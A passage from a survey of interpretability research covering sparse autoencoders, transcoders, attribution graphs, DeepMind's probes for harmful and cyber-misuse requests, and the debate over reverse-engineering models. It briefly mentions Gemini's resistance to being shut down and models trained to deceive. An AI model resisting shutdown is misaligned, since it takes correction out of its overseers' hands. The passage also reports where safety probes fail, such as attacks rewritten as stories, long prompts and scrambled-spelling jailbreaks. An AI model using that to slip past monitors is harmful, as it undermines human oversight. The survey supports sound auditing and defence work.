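Linear probes suggested that the networks follow the formula step by step. At the token that holds D, a probe could recover B^D almost perfectly and the quotient nearly as well (an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect). But when the researchers patched what the output positions read from that token, values from a prompt with a different N or a different B left every answer unchanged. Values from a prompt with a different D switched the answer to that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So the outputs take only D from this token, although its activations also contain the quotient. Probes could recover much of the same information from the networks before any training, which partly explains why they found the quotient at a token where the outputs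 don't read it.

An auditor who had relied on the probes would have described an algorithm that this route doesn't carry out. The patching results were unusually consistent. A search for a sparse circuit found one that had 93.4% accuracy with about 20% of the candidate connections, and the three networks shared 17 of the 18 routes that appeared in any of them. Changing the thresholds made little difference. The agreement is much better than in *Explanation Multiplicity*, but the network and task here are far simpler, and Darade and Thorat did not claim that the circuit was unique. They also left the last stage, where the output positions combine N, B and D, largely unexplained.

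Patching on matched prompts can't show whether a head plays the same role on different prompts. On one kind of prompt, a head may be necessary for a behaviour, contain the relevant information, and restore the behaviour when a researcher puts its activation back, but the activation may not do the same job in a different kind. Researchers can test this separately by transplanting the activation into another prompt, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did with their list-filtering heads.

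### What error rate a circuit claim can carry

No method considered here gives a general probability that a circuit found in a large language model is wrong. The AtP\* bound covers only the size of effects missed on given prompts. The 27% figure measures disagreement between analysts, who may also agree on something false. The AUROC of 0.81 measures correctness on only one small model and one task.

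Even that last figure would be a weak basis for an audit, because circuits are sparse. In a network the size of GPT-2 small, with 32,000 edges of which 1,041 belong to the circuit, a method with an AUROC of about 0.8 might find 80% of the true edges and wrongly include 20% of the others. It would return about 830 true edges and 6,190 false ones, so only 12% of its list would be correct. A method with the same AUROC could do much better if its mistakes came lower in the ranking, but which is the case can't be determined from the published score.

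Researchers can currently defend only a conditional claim about a circuit, one that states the prompts, type of patch, score and threshold they used, and how much the circuit changed when they varied each. To turn this into an error rate, they would need many networks that have known circuits and resemble the models under audit. The known circuits in these tests come from compiled toy programs and one small model trained for the purpose.

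## Tracing circuits through learned features in Gemma models

The circuits described so far are made of heads, layers and neurons. These are easy to patch, but a single one may do many unrelated jobs, as Pythia's baseball neuron does, so a circuit can contain the right parts without showing what information passes between them. In recent years, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have tried to build circuits from features instead. Features are directions in activation space that a second network learns to identify.

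### Splitting an activation into features

That second network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and computes the strengths f of a much larger number of features. It then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in a learned dictionary, and f gives the amount of each direction to add. The function σ removes negative values, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. Training minimises

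‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few features at a time. Researchers don't specify which directions the SAE should learn. They label a feature afterwards, mainly by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

Early SAEs used the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 norm) as the penalty, which grows with both the number of active features and their strength. Suppose one feature has a true strength of 1 and the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.4. The SAE minimises (1 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 0.8, so it understates the feature by a fifth. A stray signal of 0.3 shrinks to 0.1 but isn't removed. If the penalty instead counts the active features (the L0 norm), each one adds 0.4 to the loss whatever its strength. The SAE then keeps the first feature at full strength, because dropping it would add an error of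 1, and drops the stray signal, because that adds an error of only 0.09.

DeepMind's version, the JumpReLU SAE, uses this count and learns a threshold θ for each feature:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

An ordinary ReLU, which only sets negative values to zero, can also remove weak signals if the network first subtracts the threshold θ, but this shrinks strong signals too. With θ = 0.5, inputs of 0.3, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1.5, whereas JumpReLU turns them into 0, 1 and 2. JumpReLU's threshold thus determines whether a feature counts as present without changing the estimate of its strength. The threshold also makes training harder, because a tiny change in θ usually doesn't change the output and so gives no gradient to follow. DeepMind therefore uses an approximate gradient in a narrow band around the threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes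 JumpReLU's improvement over other designs as slight.

### Imitating an MLP layer

An SAE describes the activation at one place in the network. To explain how an MLP layer turns one feature into another, researchers still have to go through the neurons, and a typical feature is a mixture of a great many of them. Patching shows how two features are connected on one prompt, but not in general. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on the prompt under study. Patching on that prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature sometimes fires without activating it.

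Their solution was to train a wider, sparser replacement for the MLP layer, called a transcoder. It minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z the list of its feature activations. An SAE copies its own input, while a transcoder takes the layer's input and imitates its output. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The direct contribution of an earlier feature i to the input of a later feature j at the same token is therefore

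contribution = z_i × (d_i · e_j)

The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second is fixed after training. If the fixed factor is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 3, the feature contributes 1.5. On a prompt where the feature is inactive, it contributes nothing. The original MLP layer has no such split, because the effect of a small change in its input depends on which neurons are active.

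A similar formula covers influence through an attention head, where the input-dependent factor includes the amount of attention. Researchers can also find which tokens would activate a feature directly, without running the model on any text, by multiplying the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were pieces of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski".

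Transcoder features seemed to be as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features, although the researchers had not tuned the learning rate separately for the SAEs.

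### A circuit for semicolons in citations

To test whether the circuits explain anything, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features from GPT-2 small and tried to work out what they respond to. To avoid finding only what they expected, they looked at token positions, circuits and fixed connections, but not the tokens themselves.

One of these was feature 355 in the layer 8 transcoder. They chose a passage where it fires strongly at token 37 and traced its inputs backward.

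| Position | Source of the contribution | What the fixed weights link it to |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Two features in layer 0 | Semicolons |
| 36 | One feature in layer 0 | Years such as 1967 and 1973 |
| 35 | One feature in layer 6 | Eastern European and English surnames |
| 31 | One feature in layer 0 | An opening bracket |

The researchers labeled the layer 6 feature in two steps. They found that its strongest fixed connections were to two layer 0 features, then that the tokens that would activate those two features were surnames. They guessed that feature 355 detects semicolons between citations in brackets. After a second passage gave a similar pattern, they looked at the text and found that the first passage contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

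An auditor would want this kind of prediction, since it uses the model's weights to work out what a part of the model responds to. But the test was easier than it sounds, because features in layer 0 mostly respond to single tokens, and someone who knows which of them are active can partly reconstruct the hidden text. The researchers recognised this and ran six other case studies without that information. The method also took the attention patterns as given, so it didn't explain why the heads attended to the year and the bracket.

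They then applied transcoders to the war-dates task from the ACDC tests, in which GPT-2 small has to name a later year. A handful of transcoder features in layer 10 recovered most of the model's performance, and many more of the layer's neurons were needed to match them. These features fire on years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow. But performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature on their list, which raises the logits of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did worse than the original layer.

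### The two Gemma Scope releases

Training such dictionaries for every layer of a large model is too expensive for most academic groups. In July 2024, DeepMind therefore released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs, plus some transcoders, for its open Gemma 2 models. DeepMind hoped other researchers would use it to extend automatic circuit analysis from small models to modern ones, and to work on problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (Google DeepMind, 2024).

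Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers the base and chat-tuned versions of the Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total, far more than the Gemma models contain.

| Tool | Input | What it reconstructs | Coverage in Gemma 3 |
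|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one place in a layer | The same activations | Every layer, all sizes |
| Transcoder | Input to one MLP layer | That layer's output | Every layer, all sizes |
| Crosscoder | Activations from four layers | Activations in the same four layers | All sizes |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Inputs to all MLP layers | Outputs of all MLP layers | 270 million and 1 billion only |

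The crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders are the parts meant for circuits that run across layers. A model may build up or carry one feature over several layers, and separate SAEs would then each learn an incomplete or duplicate version of it. In DeepMind's crosscoders, a feature reads from one layer and can help reconstruct that layer and any later one in the set, but not earlier ones.

A cross-layer transcoder extends this to the computation in every MLP layer, which takes a lot of compute and memory. Each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it can write to, so the number of blocks of decoder weights grows with the square of the model's depth. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so it would need 1,953 blocks instead of 62. Researchers tracing a circuit through that model have to use the single-layer transcoders or the four-layer crosscoders.

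McDougall and colleagues note that researchers disagree on how to reliably measure an SAE's quality. Their own tests mostly concern how well SAEs reconstruct activations and whether an automated system can label the features. The questions they leave for others include whether SAEs can reveal deceptive planning or hidden goals, though auditors outside DeepMind had already used SAEs to help find a planted goal. By the time of the release, the team had moved away from basic research on SAEs, partly because of poor results on practical tasks. Gemma Scope 2 is therefore better seen as a resource for other groups than as the centre of DeepMind's own plans.

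Neuronpedia's *Examining Safety-Relevant Features and Circuits in Gemma 3*, an interactive demonstration built on the release, lets visitors explore features of the 27-billion-parameter chat model. Neuronpedia is adding circuit tracing with the new transcoders.

### Attribution graphs

These cross-layer tools are designed for a method from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) extended the transcoder analysis to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model produced one token on one prompt. The researchers applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

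Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder and substitute it for the model's MLP layers. For the prompt under study, they then freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference back as an "error node". These steps guarantee that the corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

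With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph, equal to the source's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the feature. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand and test the resulting explanation by suppressing a group in the original model.

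One of their examples repeats a prompt from DeepMind's *Fact Finding*, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph has two main paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another from the name to features for basketball. Suppressing the first group of features in either path lowered the score for "basketball" considerably but had less effect on the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

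The graph is much less clear at the name itself, where Ameisen and colleagues group together a feature for "Michael", an early feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and several features with mixed meanings, including one that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. This group represents the lookup that Nanda and colleagues had failed to explain in terms of neurons. The graph clearly shows what happens after the lookup, but it doesn't break the lookup itself into steps.

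### From Dallas to Austin in Gemma

Several groups rebuilt the method for open models within months. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, published a joint account in August 2025. One replication used DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders to trace Gemma 2 2B's computation on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

The model could answer "Austin" by first working out that the state is Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. The answer would be the same either way, so it can't show which method the model used. In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which activate features that promote saying "Austin". There are also paths straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently uses the intermediate step and the shortcut together.

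By then, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that the site had also just added a way to intervene on features in a graph. Lindsey and colleagues judged the replications generally successful but found the behaviours of small models less exciting than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

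The circuit also depends on the kind of features used to describe it. When Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied cross-layer transcoders to the war-dates task, it found features that work only for a narrow range of starting years, others that favour larger numbers whatever the starting year, and one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* takes this as confirmation that the method finds real structure, but cautions that sparse replacements may divide up a computation differently from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues point to a clearer example in addition, where other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show a collection of lookup tables. A transcoder can reproduce the output on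 every prompt and still break up the geometry that would reveal the general method.

Findings also differ on whether transcoders benefit from a "skip connection", a direct linear path from a layer's input to its output. McDougall and colleagues found that adding one to transcoders for Gemma 3 lowered reconstruction error and, on the one prompt they plotted, concentrated influence in fewer features. In the joint replication, skip connections also lowered the error in GPT-2, but the resulting graphs generally explained less of the computation, possibly because the linear path carries errors forward from earlier layers. The two findings come from different models and measures, but lower reconstruction error evidently doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

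Whether circuits need learned features is unsettled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that they don't. It repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with ordinary neurons and got similar results. The paper acknowledges that single neurons tend to be harder to interpret, but using them avoids the cost and errors of training a replacement for them.

### Features for known and unknown names

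Some of the most useful features for an auditor indicate whether a model recognises what it is asked about. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for known entities, or for questions with known answers, suppress a set of "can't answer" features. If the "can't answer" features are wrongly suppressed, the model may invent an answer instead of declining.

An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features, so it would miss this circuit, because the "can't answer" features are inactive when the question is about a famous person. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This worked because they already suspected what to compare. Choosing the relevant features from tens of millions of inactive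 ones without a hypothesis is still an open problem.

The similar features in Gemma models could provide the check that the sport probe from *Fact Finding* lacks. If a model claimed not to know a person while its known-entity features were strongly active, an auditor would have a reason to look further. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact, so these features alone couldn't establish that it was withholding anything.

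### How much the graphs miss

Ameisen and colleagues measured several of the gaps. Their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on each token, and left a reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features, with about 235 active, left an error of 21.7%. When they ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers and no error correction, its top prediction matched the original's on half the test prompts. They used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest cases.

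The 50% figure doesn't mean that half of all prompts yield a good explanation, because a replacement can give the right answer by a different mechanism, and a graph can be informative even when the uncorrected replacement gets the answer wrong. To compare mechanisms, the researchers made the same changes to features in the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries didn't fix this.

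Errors can be worst on the inputs that matter most for safety. One test prompt disguised a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training text. Attackers often write unusual prompts, so an auditor would run into this problem regularly.

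Attention is another large gap. Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph shows what a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended to the source token. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after that label but did not show how the model had selected the option. The Chinchilla study had revealed more about that step by patching individual heads. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to attention, and Neuronpedia now offers a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also traces attention.

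The fixed connections that made transcoders attractive also become hard to read at scale. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, two features that never fire together can still have a large weight between them, and that weight never affects anything the model does. Ameisen and colleagues filter out such interference by rescaling each weight V from feature i to feature j:

adjusted weight = V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

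Here a is a feature's activation and E is the average over a large set of text. If the two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. The adjustment makes many connections readable, but the result depends on the text used for the averages. A connection that matters only in rare situations, which may be the kind an auditor is looking for, could disappear from the map.

Reading a graph takes a lot of work even when the method succeeds. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method handled every case they needed, and they generally trusted human labels more than automatic ones. The learned features are also often narrower than the concepts a person would use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single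 feature for saying "during" was active on all of them. An auditor who monitored one feature for a dangerous intention might detect that intention only in some contexts.

Human labels can be wrong too. On two-digit addition, the researchers could check a feature against every possible input, and they found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from example texts alone. For instance, they had thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 covered any sum ending in 5. Features for refusal or deception can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list of their possible inputs.

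## The harmful-prompt test and DeepMind's change of direction

By early 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without knowing how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare their results with. The team then tested whether SAEs helped with a task that also mattered outside interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the mostly negative results in March 2025. By the end of that year, the team had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering.

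### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20. They labelled prompts by what the user wanted, so a harmful prompt was still labelled harmful if it contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's training to refuse.

DeepMind researchers compared classifiers that used SAE features with a linear probe on the whole activation. They expected the probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They thought a classifier limited to a few SAE features would pick up fewer of these patterns, so they predicted that it would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

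The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Some of the harmful requests came with one of four jailbreaks. Others were made harmless by changing the task, such as by asking how many words the request contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from different datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new task changes that made requests harmless. They also included harmless questions that models often refuse because they sound toxic.

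The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, so it almost always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. Classifiers with about 20 features could, and they were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind. But they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

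One possible explanation for the gap was that the SAEs had been trained on web text rather than conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half of it. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Compared with a probe on the original activation, these scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE evidently discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

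SAEs did help clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, a feature that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison. The linear probe would presumably have learned the shortcut otherwise, so the comparison somewhat favors the probe. The test also became too easy to reveal an advantage for SAEs, since no method can score much higher than 0.999.

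The test also covered only a property that the researchers could name and label in advance, so it didn't measure how useful SAEs would be for finding an unknown problem.

Smith and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't have changed direction because of this result alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had compared the two approaches on many more datasets. SAEs sometimes performed better on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of other methods brought no consistent improvement. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both, but other groups had reported disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or make them forget information.

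The DeepMind team therefore gave basic SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. The team still expected SAEs to help with investigating mysterious failures, and it encouraged research on their limitations. It said it planned to compare versions of a model, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason before answering.

### A probe for Gemini

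The linear probe's success suggested a cheap way to monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes what it took to make probes detect requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to help with cyberattacks. Screening every prompt with a second, similarly capable language model could double the cost of running the system. A probe adds very little to that cost because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed.

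The standard linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length of the team's long prompts, contains a harmful request whose 20 tokens each score 5, while every other token scores −1. The average is almost exactly −1, about the same as it would be without the request. If the probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, it returns 5.

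Taking the maximum score creates the opposite problem, because a longer text gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. Two designs that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts. For further tests, the team selected a probe that passes each activation through a small neural network, then averages the scores within each window using learned attention weights.

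| Classifier | Overall weighted error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed when rewritten as stories | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 2.04% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.7% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked to classify | 3.71% | 55.41% | 41.76% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 0.5% |

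The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. The overall figure can therefore be low even with many misses on one kind of attack.

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Sending the 8% of prompts for which its output was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the probes DeepMind has since deployed against cyber misuse in the public version of Gemini. They don't claim to have solved the problem of attackers who adapt to the defence.

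A classifier trained on labelled examples was the only method the team had developed or tested that reached production. It doesn't use circuits or SAE features, and it detects what users are asking for, so it doesn't audit Gemini's own dispositions. The near-perfect score from 2025 also poorly predicted performance in real conditions, since the same basic kind of probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt.

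### Why the team gave up on full reverse-engineering

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's team published in December 2025, explains the wider change of direction. The team mainly wants the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) to go well, and wants its work to produce results within about ten years. It says interpretability has made real discoveries, including the features for known and unknown entities, but with a very incomplete understanding of models. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed very far off.

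DeepMind changed direction partly because of self-repair, superposition that extends across layers, and the error that remains when SAEs and similar tools reconstruct activations. Larger SAEs learn new concepts that were part of the error in smaller ones, which suggests that the error contains more than noise.

The systems researchers want to understand have also changed. A typical circuit study explains one token on one prompt, while a model working as an agent may write a long chain of reasoning, call tools and respond to the results. The model randomly samples each token from its predicted probabilities and reads it as input for the next step. Gradients can't pass through this random sampling, so methods like attribution patching can't simply trace an action back through the text that led to it.

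These arguments show that the task is difficult, but the team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. The evidence on reconstruction error is fairly direct, because even a dictionary of tens of millions of features left a sizeable error in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The argument about agents depends more on what future methods can do.

In a footnote, the team suggests that networks contain some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. The team accepts methods that ignore the tail or put a limit on its influence. Such methods are reasonable for explaining a model's usual behaviour but riskier in an audit, because a rare dangerous behaviour might depend on those messy rules.

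In its post, Google DeepMind says that ambitious reverse-engineering has some value and needn't stop. It considers such work one bet among several, and argues that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical safety problems. It also says that ambitious projects should be judged by the same standard as other research, which is results on tasks rather than lower reconstruction error. It expects this view to be more controversial.

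### Proxy tasks

The team thought it had wasted much of 2024 because it measured progress on SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Improvements on that measure were hard to interpret because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a particular task. The team had learned much more from tests such as the one on harmful prompts.

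The DeepMind team now recommends choosing a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward a goal for future ones. For example, a researcher might want to identify hidden goals in powerful AI systems, which nobody can study directly yet. The researcher could train a current model to have a secret goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. The task is a good proxy only if success would convince the researcher that they were closer to identifying hidden goals in those future systems.

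Proxy tasks can mislead researchers. The post gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the task without achieving the goal.

The team recommends trying simple methods on the task first and developing something more complicated only when these fail. The simple methods include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, and training a probe. The team came to this view partly through its own investigation of Gemini's resistance to being shut down, and partly through Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where SAEs did no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

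The post allows open-ended exploration but suggests a time limit, ideally about two weeks. The researcher should then look for objective evidence that the findings are real, such as a correct prediction of how an intervention will change the model's behaviour.

### Curiosity, foresight and a possible trap

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Google DeepMind's post that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had come up with them. A researcher who has to explain in advance how a project will be useful within ten years might never begin the most valuable work. Ngo also feared that research meant to make models safer would turn into collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

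Rohin Shah, who helps lead DeepMind's safety work, replied that most progress comes from incremental approaches, and that many people believe such approaches can reduce the risk from AI substantially. Ngo answered that he didn't think a deep theory of intelligence was the only way to avoid disaster. But he thought engineering without a principled basis could also do harm, so relying on it meant relying partly on luck. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether a safety measure is worth having when nobody can tell beforehand that it will be enough.

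The post concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and that team members disagree about how much of it to do. It argues that curiosity already attracts more than enough researchers to such work, so an additional researcher should probably do something more practical. The two-week limit is less strict than it sounds, because the post describes it as a point to decide whether to continue.

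Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the post holds up as an example to follow, supports Ngo. It began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose group did the work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not particularly helpful along the way. The DeepMind team attributes the group's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, advantages that most researchers don't have.

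Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for being open about the change but called the failure of the earlier approach "entirely foreseeable". He pointed out that he had left interpretability off a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, and in May 2025 he and Laura Hiscott had published an essay, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. He blamed the safety community for admiring certain individuals too much, and named Chris Olah. Replies mostly addressed that criticism, and one commenter argued that a few people do have far more influence than others.

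The team had already accepted part of this criticism. In its post, it thanks Shah for being right about many of these points long before it was, and names several other people who had made them earlier. But it also says it would have struggled to reach its conclusion with any confidence without testing SAEs on real tasks. Hendrycks's early doubts don't show which tools would fail, and the probes and steering vectors that now look useful came partly from the same field. In August, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that reactions to the field still ranged from scepticism to dismissal, even though its successes were increasing rapidly.

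In 2026, a critic argued that the pragmatic approach was a trap. Research can succeed by teaching people how a model works or by improving a practical result, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and under the new approach it has to compete with simpler methods that don't use them. The critic predicted that the surviving projects would be those that improved a measured result, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. One example was a tool that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its descriptions may be useful, but they can also mention reasoning that didn't happen.

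The December post partly answers the critic by saying that proxy tasks can test understanding, and that beating other methods matters less when understanding is the aim. Such tasks include finding a secret goal and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The critic's worry applies more clearly to the Gemini probe, which flags a dangerous request without explaining how the model interprets the request or what it will do next. That is acceptable for a filter, but an auditor would often need the explanation as well.

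### The case for a fully readable network

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal four days after the pragmatic post appeared. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that understanding a network's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is really happening in it, and that researchers were finding increasingly simple and faithful circuits. One reply was that AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could hold a full explanation in their head. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later that month, takes a position between the two camps and argues that each misses something important.

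Gao's main evidence was a study he had led the month before, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the model to be readable, instead of training an SAE or transcoder to interpret it afterwards. Their models are small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

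They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task while everything else was frozen at its average value. The parts were much finer than the heads and layers of earlier circuits, since each connection was a single weight. At the same level of overall performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models.

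The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that second signal determines the closing mark. This circuit does the task almost perfectly by itself, and removing it from the full model badly damages performance.

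The circuit for closing nested lists let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for each opening bracket and the threshold is 0.15 (both numbers are invented). With ten tokens, a nested list averages 2/10 = 0.2, above the threshold, and a simple list averages 1/10 = 0.1, below it. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 2/40 = 0.05, so the predicted mistake is closing only one bracket.

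The full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list also caused the sparse model to close two brackets. Researchers could use the circuit to predict the model's behavior on inputs they hadn't yet studied, as an auditor would need to do. But they had started from a known task. The parts they described have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

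*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds some evidence that sparse models can be understood down to individual weights. It tested explanations of single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones could be interpreted, far more than in a dense model.

The main obstacle is computing power. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They accept that their method won't produce an interpretable frontier model or fully explain an existing one. This agrees with the assessment of the DeepMind team, who found no sign that such techniques would become efficient enough.

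They propose studying dense models indirectly, through sparse ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to print the other mark. They suggest that training a sparse model only on examples of something like deception could be a way to study a frontier model with less compute, though someone would still have to supply the examples.

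## Explaining unwanted behaviour in Gemini

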